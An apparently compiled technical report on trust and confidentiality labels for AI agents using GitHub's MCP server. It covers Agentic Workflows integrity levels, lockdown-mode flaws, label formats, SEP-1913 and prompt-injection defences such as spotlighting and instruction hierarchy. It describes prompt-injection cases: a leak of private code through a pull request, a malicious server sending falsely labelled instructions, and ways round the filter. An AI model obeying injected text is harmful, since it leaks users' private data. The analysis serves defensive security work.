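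Content can also lack a label because nobody has written the code to add one. When gokhanarkan added labels to issue searches, pull request searches still returned none, even though they used much of the same code.

### From lists of readers to a "private" mark

Early versions of the labels listed who could read private content. The first code for files named only the repository's owner, as a placeholder, because fetching the full list of collaborators could take several requests. The code for issue searches fetched the full lists. gokhanarkan calculated that a search returning 30 issues from 30 different private repositories would need 60 requests, because each repository would need one for its visibility and one for its collaborators.

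An early draft of the search code inserted the repository's owner when GitHub returned an empty list of collaborators. An automated review by GitHub's Copilot found that the owner might also be a collaborator on another repository in the results. The combined label could then include a reader when it should have been empty. The revised code kept the empty list, so the agent could not send the result to anyone.

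Version 1.0.5 replaced the lists with a single word, "public" or "private". The agent's software now looks up the actual readers when the agent is about to send data somewhere (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026). The server no longer has to make the 30 requests for collaborators during a search, and if the agent never tries to send the data, the software never looks up the readers. The later lookup also uses current access rights, so someone who lost access after the agent read the data does not count as a reader.

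With this change, the agent's software must itself keep track of which repository the data came from, because the label "private" does not identify it. If the software compares only the labels "public" and "private", it will miss leaks between private repositories, such as a summary of issues from the billing repository posted in the payroll repository.

Some users may also be unable to look up a repository's readers. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) proposed a tool that lists a repository's collaborators, which the agent's software could use for the lookup. But the list requires push access, so an agent working for someone who can only read a private repository cannot get it. The software could still let the agent write back to that repository, where the readers are the same, but it would have to block writes to other places or ask the user about them.

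## Trust levels based on authorship and review

GitHub Agentic Workflows grades content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it, so it can tell a maintainer's issue from a stranger's. Its scale has five levels:

merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked

To place an item on the scale, GitHub uses the author association, the repository's visibility and whether the content has reached the main branch.

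| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests on public repositories that do not come from a fork; everything in private repositories; content by recognized bots |
| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content by first-timers and people with no association |
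| Blocked | Content by accounts on the project's block list |

A pull request that doesn't come from a fork comes from a branch of the repository itself. Only someone with push access can create such a branch, which is presumably why the pull request counts as approved.

An outsider's merged commit ranks above an issue written by the project's owner. GitHub reasons that a maintainer has accepted the commit and nobody can change it afterwards, whereas a comment has not been reviewed.

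The distinction between "unapproved" and "none" is weaker than it looks, because "unapproved" includes first-time contributors. GitHub defines these as people who have never committed to the repository, so no maintainer there has ever accepted their work.

The author association can also be wrong. rwgk (2026), in *[no-ci] Use collaborator permission API for restricted-paths-guard trust check*, found that GitHub can list a fork pull request's author as only a contributor even if they belong to the organization and help maintain the project. In one of NVIDIA's repositories, the change replaced the association with a direct lookup of the author's permissions. In Agentic Workflows, the same mistake would put a maintainer's pull request at the "unapproved" level.

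### How the floor removes items

Each workflow has an integrity floor, which a project can set to any level except "blocked". The MCP gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers, enforces the floor.

When an agent requests a list of issues, the gateway checks whether the policy permits the request. It then fetches the list from GitHub, labels each issue, removes those below the floor and passes on the rest, following steps that GitHub lists for its filter. Because each issue has its own label, one stranger's issue doesn't affect the others, whereas the GitHub MCP server gives a whole search result one label. The removed issues never enter the agent's context.

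The agent receives a shorter list. The gateway logs each removal, including the tool, the author and the reason, so a maintainer can find out later what the agent missed.

If a project sets no floor, the default is "approved" for workflows in public repositories and "none" for those in private or internal repositories. "None" lets through everything except content from blocked users. These defaults were introduced on 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. At first, workflows that logged in as a GitHub App, an automated identity separate from any person's account, were exempt from the floor on public repositories. A release on 21 March closed this gap, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

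Within a private repository, the lack of a floor changes little because everything there counts as approved anyway. But if the workflow also reads public projects, strangers' comments on them can reach an agent with access to private files, unless the project sets a floor itself. GitHub has since added separate protections against private text reaching public places, and GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change merged in July, lets workflows opt out of them.

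GitHub recommends different minimum trust levels for different tasks. An agent that sorts incoming issues might use "unapproved", one that updates documentation "approved", and one that looks for spam "none". GitHub suggests "merged" for code review and refactoring. That level suits refactoring, but an agent reviewing new work could not see open pull requests through the GitHub tools, because they are not yet merged.

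### Calculating an item's level

A project can adjust the level of particular items. Two of the adjustments use issue labels, which have nothing to do with integrity labels until the project gives them that role. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* sets the order of calculation:

1. **Base level.** The gateway assigns a level from the table above.
2. **Blocked users.** If the author is on the block list, the level is "blocked" and the calculation ends.
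3. **Refusal labels.** If the item has an issue label that the project reserves for keeping agents away, the level is "none".
4. **Trusted users.** If the author is on the project's trusted list, the level is max(base, approved).
5. **Approval labels.** If the item has an issue label that the project reserves for vetted content, the level is again max(base, approved).
6. **No adjustment.** In all other cases the item keeps its base level.

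The gateway stops at the first adjustment that applies and then compares the result with the floor. Blocking therefore overrides everything, and a refusal label overrides both the trusted list and an approval label. Because the gateway takes the maximum, trust can only raise a level, so a merged commit by a trusted user stays "merged".

A refusal label has no effect in a workflow whose floor is "none", because the label assigns the level "none". Only blocking hides an item at every floor. An organization can maintain all four lists centrally, and the gateway adds the central entries to each workflow's own lists. A security team can then block an account in every workflow without editing any of them.

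Suppose the Pacman project uses the default floor, "approved". It has put a contractor called Farid on its trusted list, and it uses "human-reviewed" as an approval label and "needs-security-review" as a refusal label. Farid has had code merged before but isn't a collaborator, so GitHub lists him as a contributor.

Farid opens an issue about a crash. Its base level is "unapproved". He isn't on the block list and the issue has no refusal label, so the gateway checks the trusted list. Farid is on it, so the level rises to max(unapproved, approved), which is "approved", and the agent can see the issue. A maintainer then realizes that an attacker could exploit the crash and adds "needs-security-review". The gateway checks for this refusal label before it checks the trusted list, so the level falls to "none" and the agent can no longer see the issue. If another maintainer adds "human-reviewed",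 that label has no effect until someone removes the refusal label.

Since version 0.68.2, projects can also let emoji reactions change an item's level. By default, a thumbs-up or heart raises it to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". Only reactions from people at "approved" or above count. A negative reaction overrides a positive one, the trusted list and approval labels, but blocking overrides every reaction.

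A second example uses these defaults. Gwen, who has no association with Pacman, comments on an issue:

| Event | Level of the comment | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gwen posts the comment | None | No |
| Another stranger adds a heart | None | No, because strangers' reactions don't count |
| A maintainer adds a thumbs-up | Approved | Yes |
| A second maintainer adds a thumbs-down | None | No |
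| The project blocks Gwen | Blocked | No, at any floor |

GitHub's rules don't settle the trust level of an issue that has both a refusal label and a heart reaction from a maintainer. The specification's order of calculation omits reactions, and GitHub's account of how reactions rank omits refusal labels. The cautious answer is "none", since a project adds a refusal label specifically to keep agents away.

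Reactions are quick to add, but people already use them for other things. A maintainer who adds a heart to thank a stranger for a bug report also endorses the report's text for the agent, perhaps without reading it closely. A thumbs-down on an unpopular feature request hides the request from the agent, even if the text is harmless.

Approval labels carry a risk because anyone who can label issues, including another agent, can endorse them. The gateway checks who left a reaction, but for a label the specification only requires that the item has it.

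### Commands that run before the agent

A workflow can run set-up commands before the agent starts, such as using GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, to download a list of issues for the agent to work through. If those commands were unfiltered, a stranger's text could reach the agent in a file without passing through the gateway. When a workflow sets a floor, Agentic Workflows therefore routes its `gh` commands through a separate filter.

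This filter applies only the floor and the limits on which repositories the workflow may read. It does not use the lists of blocked users, trusted users, approval labels and refusal labels, because the software works out those lists after the filter has started.

The omission can keep out content from trusted users and let in content from blocked ones. In the Pacman example, a set-up command could not fetch Farid's issue, because without the trusted list it stays at "unapproved". If an attacker took over a collaborator's account and the project blocked it, the command could still fetch that account's comments, which have a base level of "approved". A project that relies on its block list should therefore have the agent fetch issues itself, through the gateway. Projects can also turn off the set-up filter completely, and the gateway will still filter what the agent requests.

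### Lockdown mode and its flaws

Before it had the five levels, Agentic Workflows relied on lockdown mode, a GitHub MCP server option from December 2025 that hides public content written by people without push access. Lockdown mode has no intermediate levels, and a maintainer cannot use it to endorse an individual issue from a stranger.

At launch, GitHub listed the tools that lockdown mode affected, all of which read a single issue or pull request, or its comments, reviews or sub-issues. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories.

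In Agentic Workflows, an agent that had to read strangers' issues could not use lockdown mode, so GitHub advised projects to turn it off for issue triage, planning and spam detection. With the five levels, a project can choose an intermediate level of restriction. GitHub removed the lockdown setting from Agentic Workflows on 19 March 2026, two days after the new defaults arrived, but the MCP server still offers the mode to other agents.

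Developers fixed two flaws in the server's lockdown mode in 2026, one of them in how it looked up push access. In *Fix lockdown mode permission check*, kerobbi (2026) explained that the server requested the repository's list of collaborators, which only a token with write or admin access can retrieve. For other tokens, GitHub returned an empty list and no error. The server therefore treated everyone as lacking push access and blocked all content, including the maintainers' own. After the fix, the server looks up one author's permission at a time.

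The security company Aikido rates the flaw as high risk, gives version 1.0.3 as the fix, and warns that malicious users could have bypassed the filter, but it gives no example of a bypass. kerobbi's explanation suggests the opposite, since an empty list makes the filter too strict, and errors in the old code also led it to block content. There is therefore good evidence that lockdown mode hid too much, but little that it let attackers through.

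The new lookup did not solve the problem for everyone, although kerobbi expected it to work with any token on a public repository. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026) described a test on two issues in the MCP server's repository, one by an outsider and one by a presumed maintainer. Lockdown mode blocked both because the tester's token was not allowed to look up either author's permission. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people who help maintain a project, but not visitors. The test covers only one token and one repository, but the failed lookup appears in the error message, so the cause is fairly clear.

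The other flaw affected servers that several people share. The server kept a store of permission lookups, and it created that store with the credentials of whoever connected first. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, which reproduces GitHub's security advisory, explains that the server then used those credentials to answer lockdown questions for every later user. The flaw had three effects:

- The server compared logins with the first user's name instead of the current user's, so it could misjudge whose content was whose.
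- It judged whether a repository was private, and who had push access, by what the first user could see. A wrong answer could pass a stranger's text to the model.
- If the first user's token expired, every later lookup failed until someone restarted the server.

The advisory includes a test program that shows two users getting the same store but does not carry out an attack. GitHub rates the severity as medium. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), published in June, the flaw affected versions from 0.22.0 onward until version 1.1.2 fixed it.

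Both flaws were in the lookup, not the trust rule. Even a simple rule such as "show only text by people with push access" depends on sending GitHub the right query with the right person's credentials. Author association avoids the extra request because GitHub includes it with each issue or comment, but rwgk found that it can be inaccurate.

### The same six items under three schemes

Lockdown mode, the five-level scale and the visibility-based labels of the GitHub MCP server often give different results for the same text. The table uses the default floors for the five-level scale.

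| Item | Lockdown mode | Five-level scale | Visibility-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's merged commit in a public repository | Shown | Merged: shown | Untrusted, public |
| A maintainer's issue in a public repository | Shown | Approved: shown | Untrusted, public |
| A past contributor's comment on a public issue | Withheld | Unapproved: withheld | Untrusted, public |
| A stranger's issue in a public repository | Withheld | None: withheld | Untrusted, public |
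| A contractor's issue in a private repository | Shown | Approved: shown | Untrusted, private |
| A commit on a private repository's main branch | Shown | Merged: shown | Trusted, private |

The five-level scale treats text as safe for an agent once a maintainer merges it, and the visibility-based labels don't, so they give opposite answers on the outsider's merged commit. Lockdown mode shows the commit simply because its checks cover issues and pull requests but not commits.

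Neither assumption about merging always holds. A maintainer of a small project may read every line of a patch, while a large project may merge thousands of lines of test data that nobody reads in full. But a coding agent has to read the main branch to do its job, and it would be useless on many open-source projects if its software withheld merged code written by outsiders. A scheme that works by withholding content therefore has little choice but to accept that code. The visibility-based labels can be stricter because they let the agent read the commit and only limit what it may do afterwards.

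The schemes split differently on the contractor's issue. Lockdown mode and the five-level scale both treat everyone with access to a private repository as trustworthy. The visibility-based labels extend that trust to committed files but not to issues. A customer's email pasted into a private issue would count as approved on the five-level scale, even if an attacker had written it.

On a public repository, lockdown mode and the five-level scale at its default floor seem to differ mainly in whom they count as insiders. Lockdown mode checks whether the author can push to the repository. The five-level scale accepts any member of the organization that owns the repository, including members without push access. In a company with thousands of employees, that is a much larger group, and an attacker would need to take over only one member's account.

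### What the filter withheld in GitHub's own project

GitHub uses Agentic Workflows to maintain the tool's own repository, where an agent writes reports on what the filter removes. The figures below come from GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-03-19* (2026) and GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-04-01* (2026). DIFC stands for decentralized information-flow control.

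| | 19 March report | 1 April report |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,543 | 439 |
| Workflow runs with removals | 52 | 13 |
| Removals from issue lists | 1,132 (73%) | 341 (78%) |
| Removals from issue searches | 244 (16%) | 85 (19%) |
| Removals tagged "unapproved" | 210 (14%) | 97 (22%) |
| Agents with the most removals | Auto-Triage Issues (616), AI Moderator (615) | Auto-Triage Issues (235), Issue Triage Agent (80) |

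The 1,543 removals include repeats of the same issue, because the log adds an entry each time the gateway removes an item. The two busiest agents requested lists of issues 20 to 25 times per run, so one stranger's issue could account for dozens of entries. Each report nominally covers a week but has entries for only two days.

In March, 95% of the removals happened on the 19th. The report attributes the jump to a busy day for issues, but the new default floor is at least as likely a cause. It was introduced two days earlier, the same day GitHub declared the filter ready for general use.

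These numbers do not measure attacks, and neither report identifies an attack among the removed items. In the April report, two issues came up in nearly every run of some agents. One reported a broken feature, and the other requested an improvement to how the software assigns tasks to agents. Both look like the ordinary feedback that a triage agent is meant to sort. The agents kept finding these issues and failing to read them, run after run.

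The filter also removed five results from the tool that returns the account's own profile, which no stranger can edit. The March report suggests that a cautious default caused these removals.

Lowering the floor to "unapproved", as GitHub recommends for triage, would have kept only 14% of the removed items in March and 22% in April, if the reports recorded the tags correctly. The levels are cumulative, so an item at "unapproved" has both the "none" and "unapproved" tags. Every removed item had the "none" tag, but few also had "unapproved". The April report incorrectly describes the "unapproved" tag as a sign that someone had reviewed and rejected the item, when the tag only reflects the author's history.

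Later counts varied widely. GitHub recorded 940 removals on 6 April alone, mostly because one agent was compiling a report on the organization's health. GitHub's *[security-observability] Daily Security Observability Report — 2026-05-13* (2026) reports 23 removals for the week to 13 May, and GitHub's *[security-observability] Daily Security Observability Report — 2026-05-21* (2026) reports none for the week to 21 May. The totals depend heavily on which agents ran and what they requested, so the decline doesn't show that fewer strangers were posting.

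Filtering an issue list can mislead an agent about the state of a project. On 18 March, the day after the default floor was introduced, GitHub described how Auto-Triage Issues had found no open issues and posted a summary saying so. The log has 70 removals for that day and 1,473 for the next, mostly from issue lists. The repository may well have had open issues that the agent couldn't see. The same agent later handled filtered content better. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 20 April, it found an issue whose title the filter had withheld, left the issue unlabelled and asked the maintainers to look at it. This is safe, but the maintainers then have to sort such issues themselves.

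GitHub's remedy is to divide the work between agents with different minimum trust levels. *Example*, GitHub's guide to automated repository maintenance, describes a triage agent, Repo Assist, that reads issues with the minimum set to "unapproved" and may only add labels and comments. The software blocks any other change the agent attempts. Agents that edit code keep a minimum of "approved" or "merged", and they see an outsider's issue only after a maintainer has endorsed it.

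Contrary to the guide, Repo Assist doesn't see all incoming content from untrusted users at the "unapproved" floor. The gateway still removes issues by people with no association, who wrote most of what the filter withheld in GitHub's own project. A triage agent needs a floor of "none" to read those issues, and then only the limits on what it can do protect it. Those limits have to stop it from adding the approval label. Otherwise, a stranger's issue could lead the agent to endorse it, and the text would then pass the floor of the agents that edit code.

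## Passing labels from the tool server to the agent

The GitHub MCP server can look up whether a repository is private, but the software that controls what the agent may do runs elsewhere and has only the information the server sends. MCP has no official field for labels, so GitHub and Microsoft put them in `_meta`, a field the protocol provides for extra information about a message.

### Labels in tool results

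MCP messages use JSON, a text format made up of named fields. When an agent reads an issue on the public Pacman project with labels turned on, the result looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "The game crashes on level 3." }],
  "_meta": {
    "ifc": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" }
  }
}
```

The key `ifc` in gokhanarkan's server code stands for information-flow control. The server's code fills in `_meta`, so the issue's author controls the text but not the label. Typing a fake label into the issue would change only the text.

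A user receives labels by adding the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` to the server's configuration. Agents that don't support the key ignore it and work as before. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recommend `_meta` for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard, but note that off-the-shelf agents won't act on a key their developers don't know about.

### Labels on single fields

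Microsoft's prototype can label single fields of a message, and it labels the agent's tool calls as well as the results. It uses JSONPath, a notation for pointing at parts of a JSON message. The path `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.body` means the argument called "body". In this example of the format, an agent that has read a stranger's Pacman issue comments on an issue in the private payroll repository:

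```json
{
  "name": "add_issue_comment",
  "arguments": {
    "owner": "example",
    "repo": "payroll",
    "issue_number": 12,
    "body": "The timeout comes from the tax table."
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
      "$.arguments.body": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["ana", "ben", "chloe"]
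      }
    }
  }
}
```

The label on `$` is the agent's context label. The body has a stricter confidentiality label than the context, so the main model cannot have read it. The agent's software must have kept the text in a variable and inserted it into the call. Because the body has its own label, a policy engine can compare the people allowed to read the body with the people who can see the payroll issue.

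Labels on calls also help servers whose tools transform text. If an agent sends a private file to a formatting tool, the formatted version is private too, but the server can label it correctly only if the call includes the original's label. Because MCP has no sessions, each call needs its own labels.

A server doesn't have to label every field. A field without a label takes the label of the object that contains it, and an object without a label takes its label from the fields inside it. Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify how several labels combine on the way up, but a join is the natural choice. Suppose a search returns one Pacman issue and one payroll issue, and the server labels only the two issues:

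| Part of the result | Label the server sends | Label that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole result | None | Untrusted, private |
| Pacman issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Title of the Pacman issue | None | Untrusted, public |
| Payroll issue | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Title of the payroll issue | None | Untrusted, private |

An explicit label overrides this inheritance. In the call above, the whole message keeps its "public" label even though the body is private. That is fine for a call, where the top label describes the context, but it would be dangerous in a result, because an agent that reads only the top label would treat the private field as public.

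A server can label individual fields only if its results are divided into fields. pkg.go.dev's *Package ifc* describes a result from GitHub's server as a single block of content, so a label has to apply to the whole block. MCP also lets a server return the same information twice, once as text and once as structured data, and a label on a structured field would not cover the copy in the text. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November includes a plan to redesign tool results because developers have handled the two forms inconsistently. Paths written for today's results may stop working after the redesign.

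The prototype and GitHub's server are not yet compatible. One uses the key `com.github.ifc/labels` and the other uses `ifc`, so software that looks for one key will miss labels under the other. The prototype sends a set of paths, each with a label, while GitHub's server sends a single label, which is easy to convert because it can become the label for `$`.

Reader sets are harder to convert. GitHub's server sends only the word "private", whereas Microsoft's format can list the readers' account identifiers. If one list contains GitHub usernames and another contains Microsoft account numbers, their intersection is empty even when both identify the same people. Software that combines the lists needs a reliable way to match the accounts.

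### When the server sends no labels

Most MCP servers send no labels. Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and such a server and adds them. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of the results, write a Python function that computes their labels from the labels of the arguments, and write or choose a policy. So far, Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own Work IQ servers, which handle email and Teams messages. Developers also have to maintain the labelling functions, since a change to a tool can make its function wrong.

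Labelling each tool once takes less work than labelling each result. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that uses per-tool labels. A developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of each tool's data source and write destination as high or low. The gateway then tracks the session's confidentiality level.

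This works badly for GitHub, where one tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either returning the repository's confidentiality with each result, as GitHub's server now does, or splitting the tool into one for public files and one for private files.

SAMOS has no integrity labels. In a case study based on the attack on GitHub's MCP server, it blocks the agent from reading a private repository because the session has already read public issues. That stops the theft, but the same rule would stop a developer's agent from reading a public bug report and then the private code it concerns. The thesis walks through this one attack and does not measure how often the rule blocks ordinary work.

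The agent's software can also make a safe guess from tool annotations, which are short descriptions of a tool's behaviour that servers can include in their tool lists. MCP added them in March 2025. Four of them bear on risk, and each has a cautious default:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
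| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

Microsoft suggests assuming that everything in a tool's arguments may end up in its result. The software would then mark results from open-world tools as untrusted, and results from tools that require a sign-in as private:

result label = argument labels ⊔ (untrusted, if open-world) ⊔ (private, if sign-in required)

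The software can also use the same annotations to determine which calls to allow. Under Microsoft's scheme, it allows any call to a read-only tool that isn't open-world. It allows a call to an open-world read-only tool only when every argument is public, because even a web search can leak a secret in the search terms. Calls to destructive tools may always need the user's approval.

If GitHub's server sent no labels and its tools counted as open-world, the formula would label every result that required a sign-in as untrusted and private. Robust declassification would then prevent an agent that had read a stranger's issue on the Pacman project from replying to it, although everything the agent had read was public. The server's actual label, "untrusted, public", allows the reply.

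The guess also relies on annotations, but Dumbris (2026) reports in *MCP Tool Annotations* that most servers don't include any, in which case the defaults treat every tool as potentially destructive and any call might need approval. When annotations are present, "open-world" is vague. It can mean anything outside a company's network or anything outside the user's computer, and it doesn't distinguish between reading hostile text and sending data out. A tool for a company's internal issue tracker might count as closed-world, yet return a stranger's email that an employee pasted in.

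### SEP-1913, a proposed standard

Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, would give servers a standard way to describe the data they return. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the proposal, which the MCP maintainers say grew out of gaps the two companies found when running MCP in production.

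Morrow, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, listed the fields in November 2025. Dumbris describes how they combine over a session:

| Field in a result | What it describes | Value after several results |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | How sensitive the data is: low, medium or high | The highest so far |
| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private | True if any result was private |
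| `openWorldHint` | Whether the data comes from an open-world source | True if any result did |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Whether there are signs of malicious activity | True if any result had them |
| `attribution` | Where the data came from | A growing list of sources |

These are joins with a different name. The agent's requests would carry the same kinds of annotation, so a server could refuse private data or handle it differently.

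The proposal includes degrees of sensitivity and a list of sources, which the labels on GitHub's server lack. But none of its listed fields contains a reader set. An agent could tell that payroll and billing issues are both private, but it would have to infer from the attribution that they have different permitted readers, if the attribution were precise enough.

SEP-1913 also allows a separate annotation for each item in a list of search results. GitHub's labelling package doesn't allow this for its own labels, but the two approaches are compatible if the agent's software joins the annotations of all the items it shows the model.

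kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, offers an experimental Python implementation, with examples that include a medical clinic's server with eight annotated tools. It has categories for health, financial and personal data, as well as fields for where data goes and how severe an action's outcome could be. This pull request was still open in the latest available copy.

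In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1913 as a draft, meaning it had a sponsor and was under informal review. The charter set up a group led by Morrow and Reichel to discuss annotations, but the group can only make recommendations. One of the group's open questions is whether tool results should carry annotations at all.

As far as the public record shows, the proposal has not advanced since. It is not in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October. The November roadmap doesn't list trust or sensitivity labels as a priority, so the proposal faces a longer wait and needs a stronger justification. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), the next version is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final two and a half months earlier. To be included,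 SEP-1913 would have to pass formal review by mid-January, which is unlikely.

Microsoft also plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal covering labels and policies. For now, agents that use labels have to support each server's format separately.

### Labels from dishonest servers

A label is only a claim by the server that sends it. When MCP's designers first discussed tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an agent's software could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the original proposal, argued that the software should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. As a compromise, the specification defines annotations as hints and requires software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

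The same problem applies to labels on data. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy argues that SEP-1913 would let honest servers express more without making dishonest ones easier to detect.

Suppose a developer connects an agent to GitHub and to a malicious weather server. The weather server can't access the developer's private repositories, but it can return instructions falsely labelled "trusted, public". If the agent follows them by reading private code and publishing it, robust declassification allows the release because the label has left the agent's context trusted.

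False labels are dangerous only when they are too lenient. If a server marks public, harmless text as untrusted and private, the worst outcome is unnecessary blocks and prompts. The agent's software can therefore set a minimum restriction for each server and join it with the server's label. With a minimum of "untrusted, public", the weather server's "trusted" label would have no effect, but a "private" label would still apply.

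Another reply is to accept lenient labels only from known servers. This is reasonable for GitHub's own server, since GitHub already stores the code and decides who can read it. A company can likewise trust the servers it runs. However, the protocol's maintainers say most agents treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an extension to MCP that would control which servers an agent may use, at what level of sensitivity, and with which tools.

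A server's labels can be wrong even when the agent knows who runs it. An honest developer wrote the "public wins" draft of GitHub's issue search, and an agent that trusted labels because they came from GitHub would have accepted the draft's incorrect ones.

Users can also have a gateway that they control assign labels instead of the server, so that a malicious server cannot choose its own label. But the server can still mislead the gateway if the gateway relies on it for facts such as whether a repository is private. SAMOS avoids the issue by assuming that tools behave honestly. A gateway is safer if it assigns a fixed, strict label to each unknown server or checks repository visibility with GitHub directly.

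Every call passes through the gateway, so it must be trusted too. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source gateway, cMCP, that checks calls inside protected hardware and produces a signed record of each one. The record is evidence that the gateway checked the call, but not that the policy it applied was right. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such hardware with equipment costing under $1,000, though the attack requires physical access to the machine.

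The maintainers advise against using annotations as guarantees. If a tool must not send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. Ntousakis suggests connecting annotations to these controls. The developer declares which network addresses and files a tool needs, and the deployment blocks everything else. If the declaration is too narrow, the tool stops working, but it gains no extra access.

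Such controls work even when a server supplies false information, but they are often too coarse for repository content. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the agent leaked private data through a pull request on GitHub, which it needed to access for its normal work. A network rule that allows ordinary pull requests would allow that one too. To distinguish the leak from an ordinary pull request, the agent's software still needs labels from a source the user has reason to trust.

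## Marking untrusted text for the model to read

An agent's software can use a label in two ways. It can keep the label as data outside the prompt and check it before each tool call, so the outcome doesn't depend on how the model reads the text. It can also put a warning or marker into the prompt so that the model treats the text with suspicion. When an agent reads a stranger's issue on the Pacman project, its software could record "untrusted, public" for the check and also tell the model that the next passage comes from a stranger.

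The second use relies on the model's judgement. Microsoft argues that security cannot rest solely on such "probabilistic mitigations".

### Delimiters and transformed text

The simplest markers are delimiters, symbols that the software places before and after untrusted text. The standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared delimiters with two ways of transforming the text itself. The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded.

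| Method | What the software does | Successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts symbols before and after the text | About half as many as without a defence |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character | 3.1% when summarizing |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a code such as base64 | 0% when summarizing |

Datamarking suits emails better than source code. Hines and colleagues warn that it may not work on code because spaces and line breaks often carry meaning there. Encoding avoids that problem, but the model has to decode the text correctly. GPT-4 managed this in 2024, while GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less accurate at its ordinary tasks when the text was encoded.

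It isn't clear why these transformations help. Hines and colleagues suggested that they separate untrusted text from instructions inside the model. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points to a cruder effect. It describes inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. The marker worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, so the model no longer processed them as usual. If that is right, the defence works more by garbling the attack than by identifying where the text came from.

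The 2024 results have not carried over to newer agents. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight Google model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time without spotlighting and 43.9% with it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes GitHub tasks, the figures were 53.4% and 54.6%. One likely reason is that the newer attacks are meant to make an agent take actions, which is a harder test than a request for one keyword.

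### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give more weight to some sources than to others. OpenAI trains its models on this order:

system > developer > user > tool

The system message comes from the model's provider and the developer message from whoever built the application. Tool results, including any issue or file a coding agent fetches, come last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then:

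- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a user forbids the agent to open pull requests, the model should ignore an instruction in an issue to open one.

The Invariant Labs demonstration shows a gap in this rule. Reading private repositories does not contradict the user's request to look at the open issues, so the rule, taken literally, would allow the agent to follow the attacker's instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a tool result can supply information for the task but has no authority to add instructions, even if the agent could still finish the original task after following them.

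Ranking by source is also coarser than an integrity label. A maintainer's file and a stranger's issue both arrive as tool results, so they get the same rank.

To train a model on the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction and a short program that grades the response. An attacker model writes a conflicting lower-priority message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the grade. Training then rewards responses that obey the high-priority instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so the model cannot score well by refusing everything. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds training examples built from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions.

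After this training, GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when the same model also screened the responses. The tasks involved conflicts such as getting the model to use a banned word, so the rates don't carry over directly to coding agents. But they do show that a model can score perfectly on a fixed test and still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

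### Ignoring too much

Tool results often contain instructions that the agent should follow. A project's README may explain how to run the tests, and an error message may name the missing package. A model trained to treat all such guidance as untrusted is safer but less useful.

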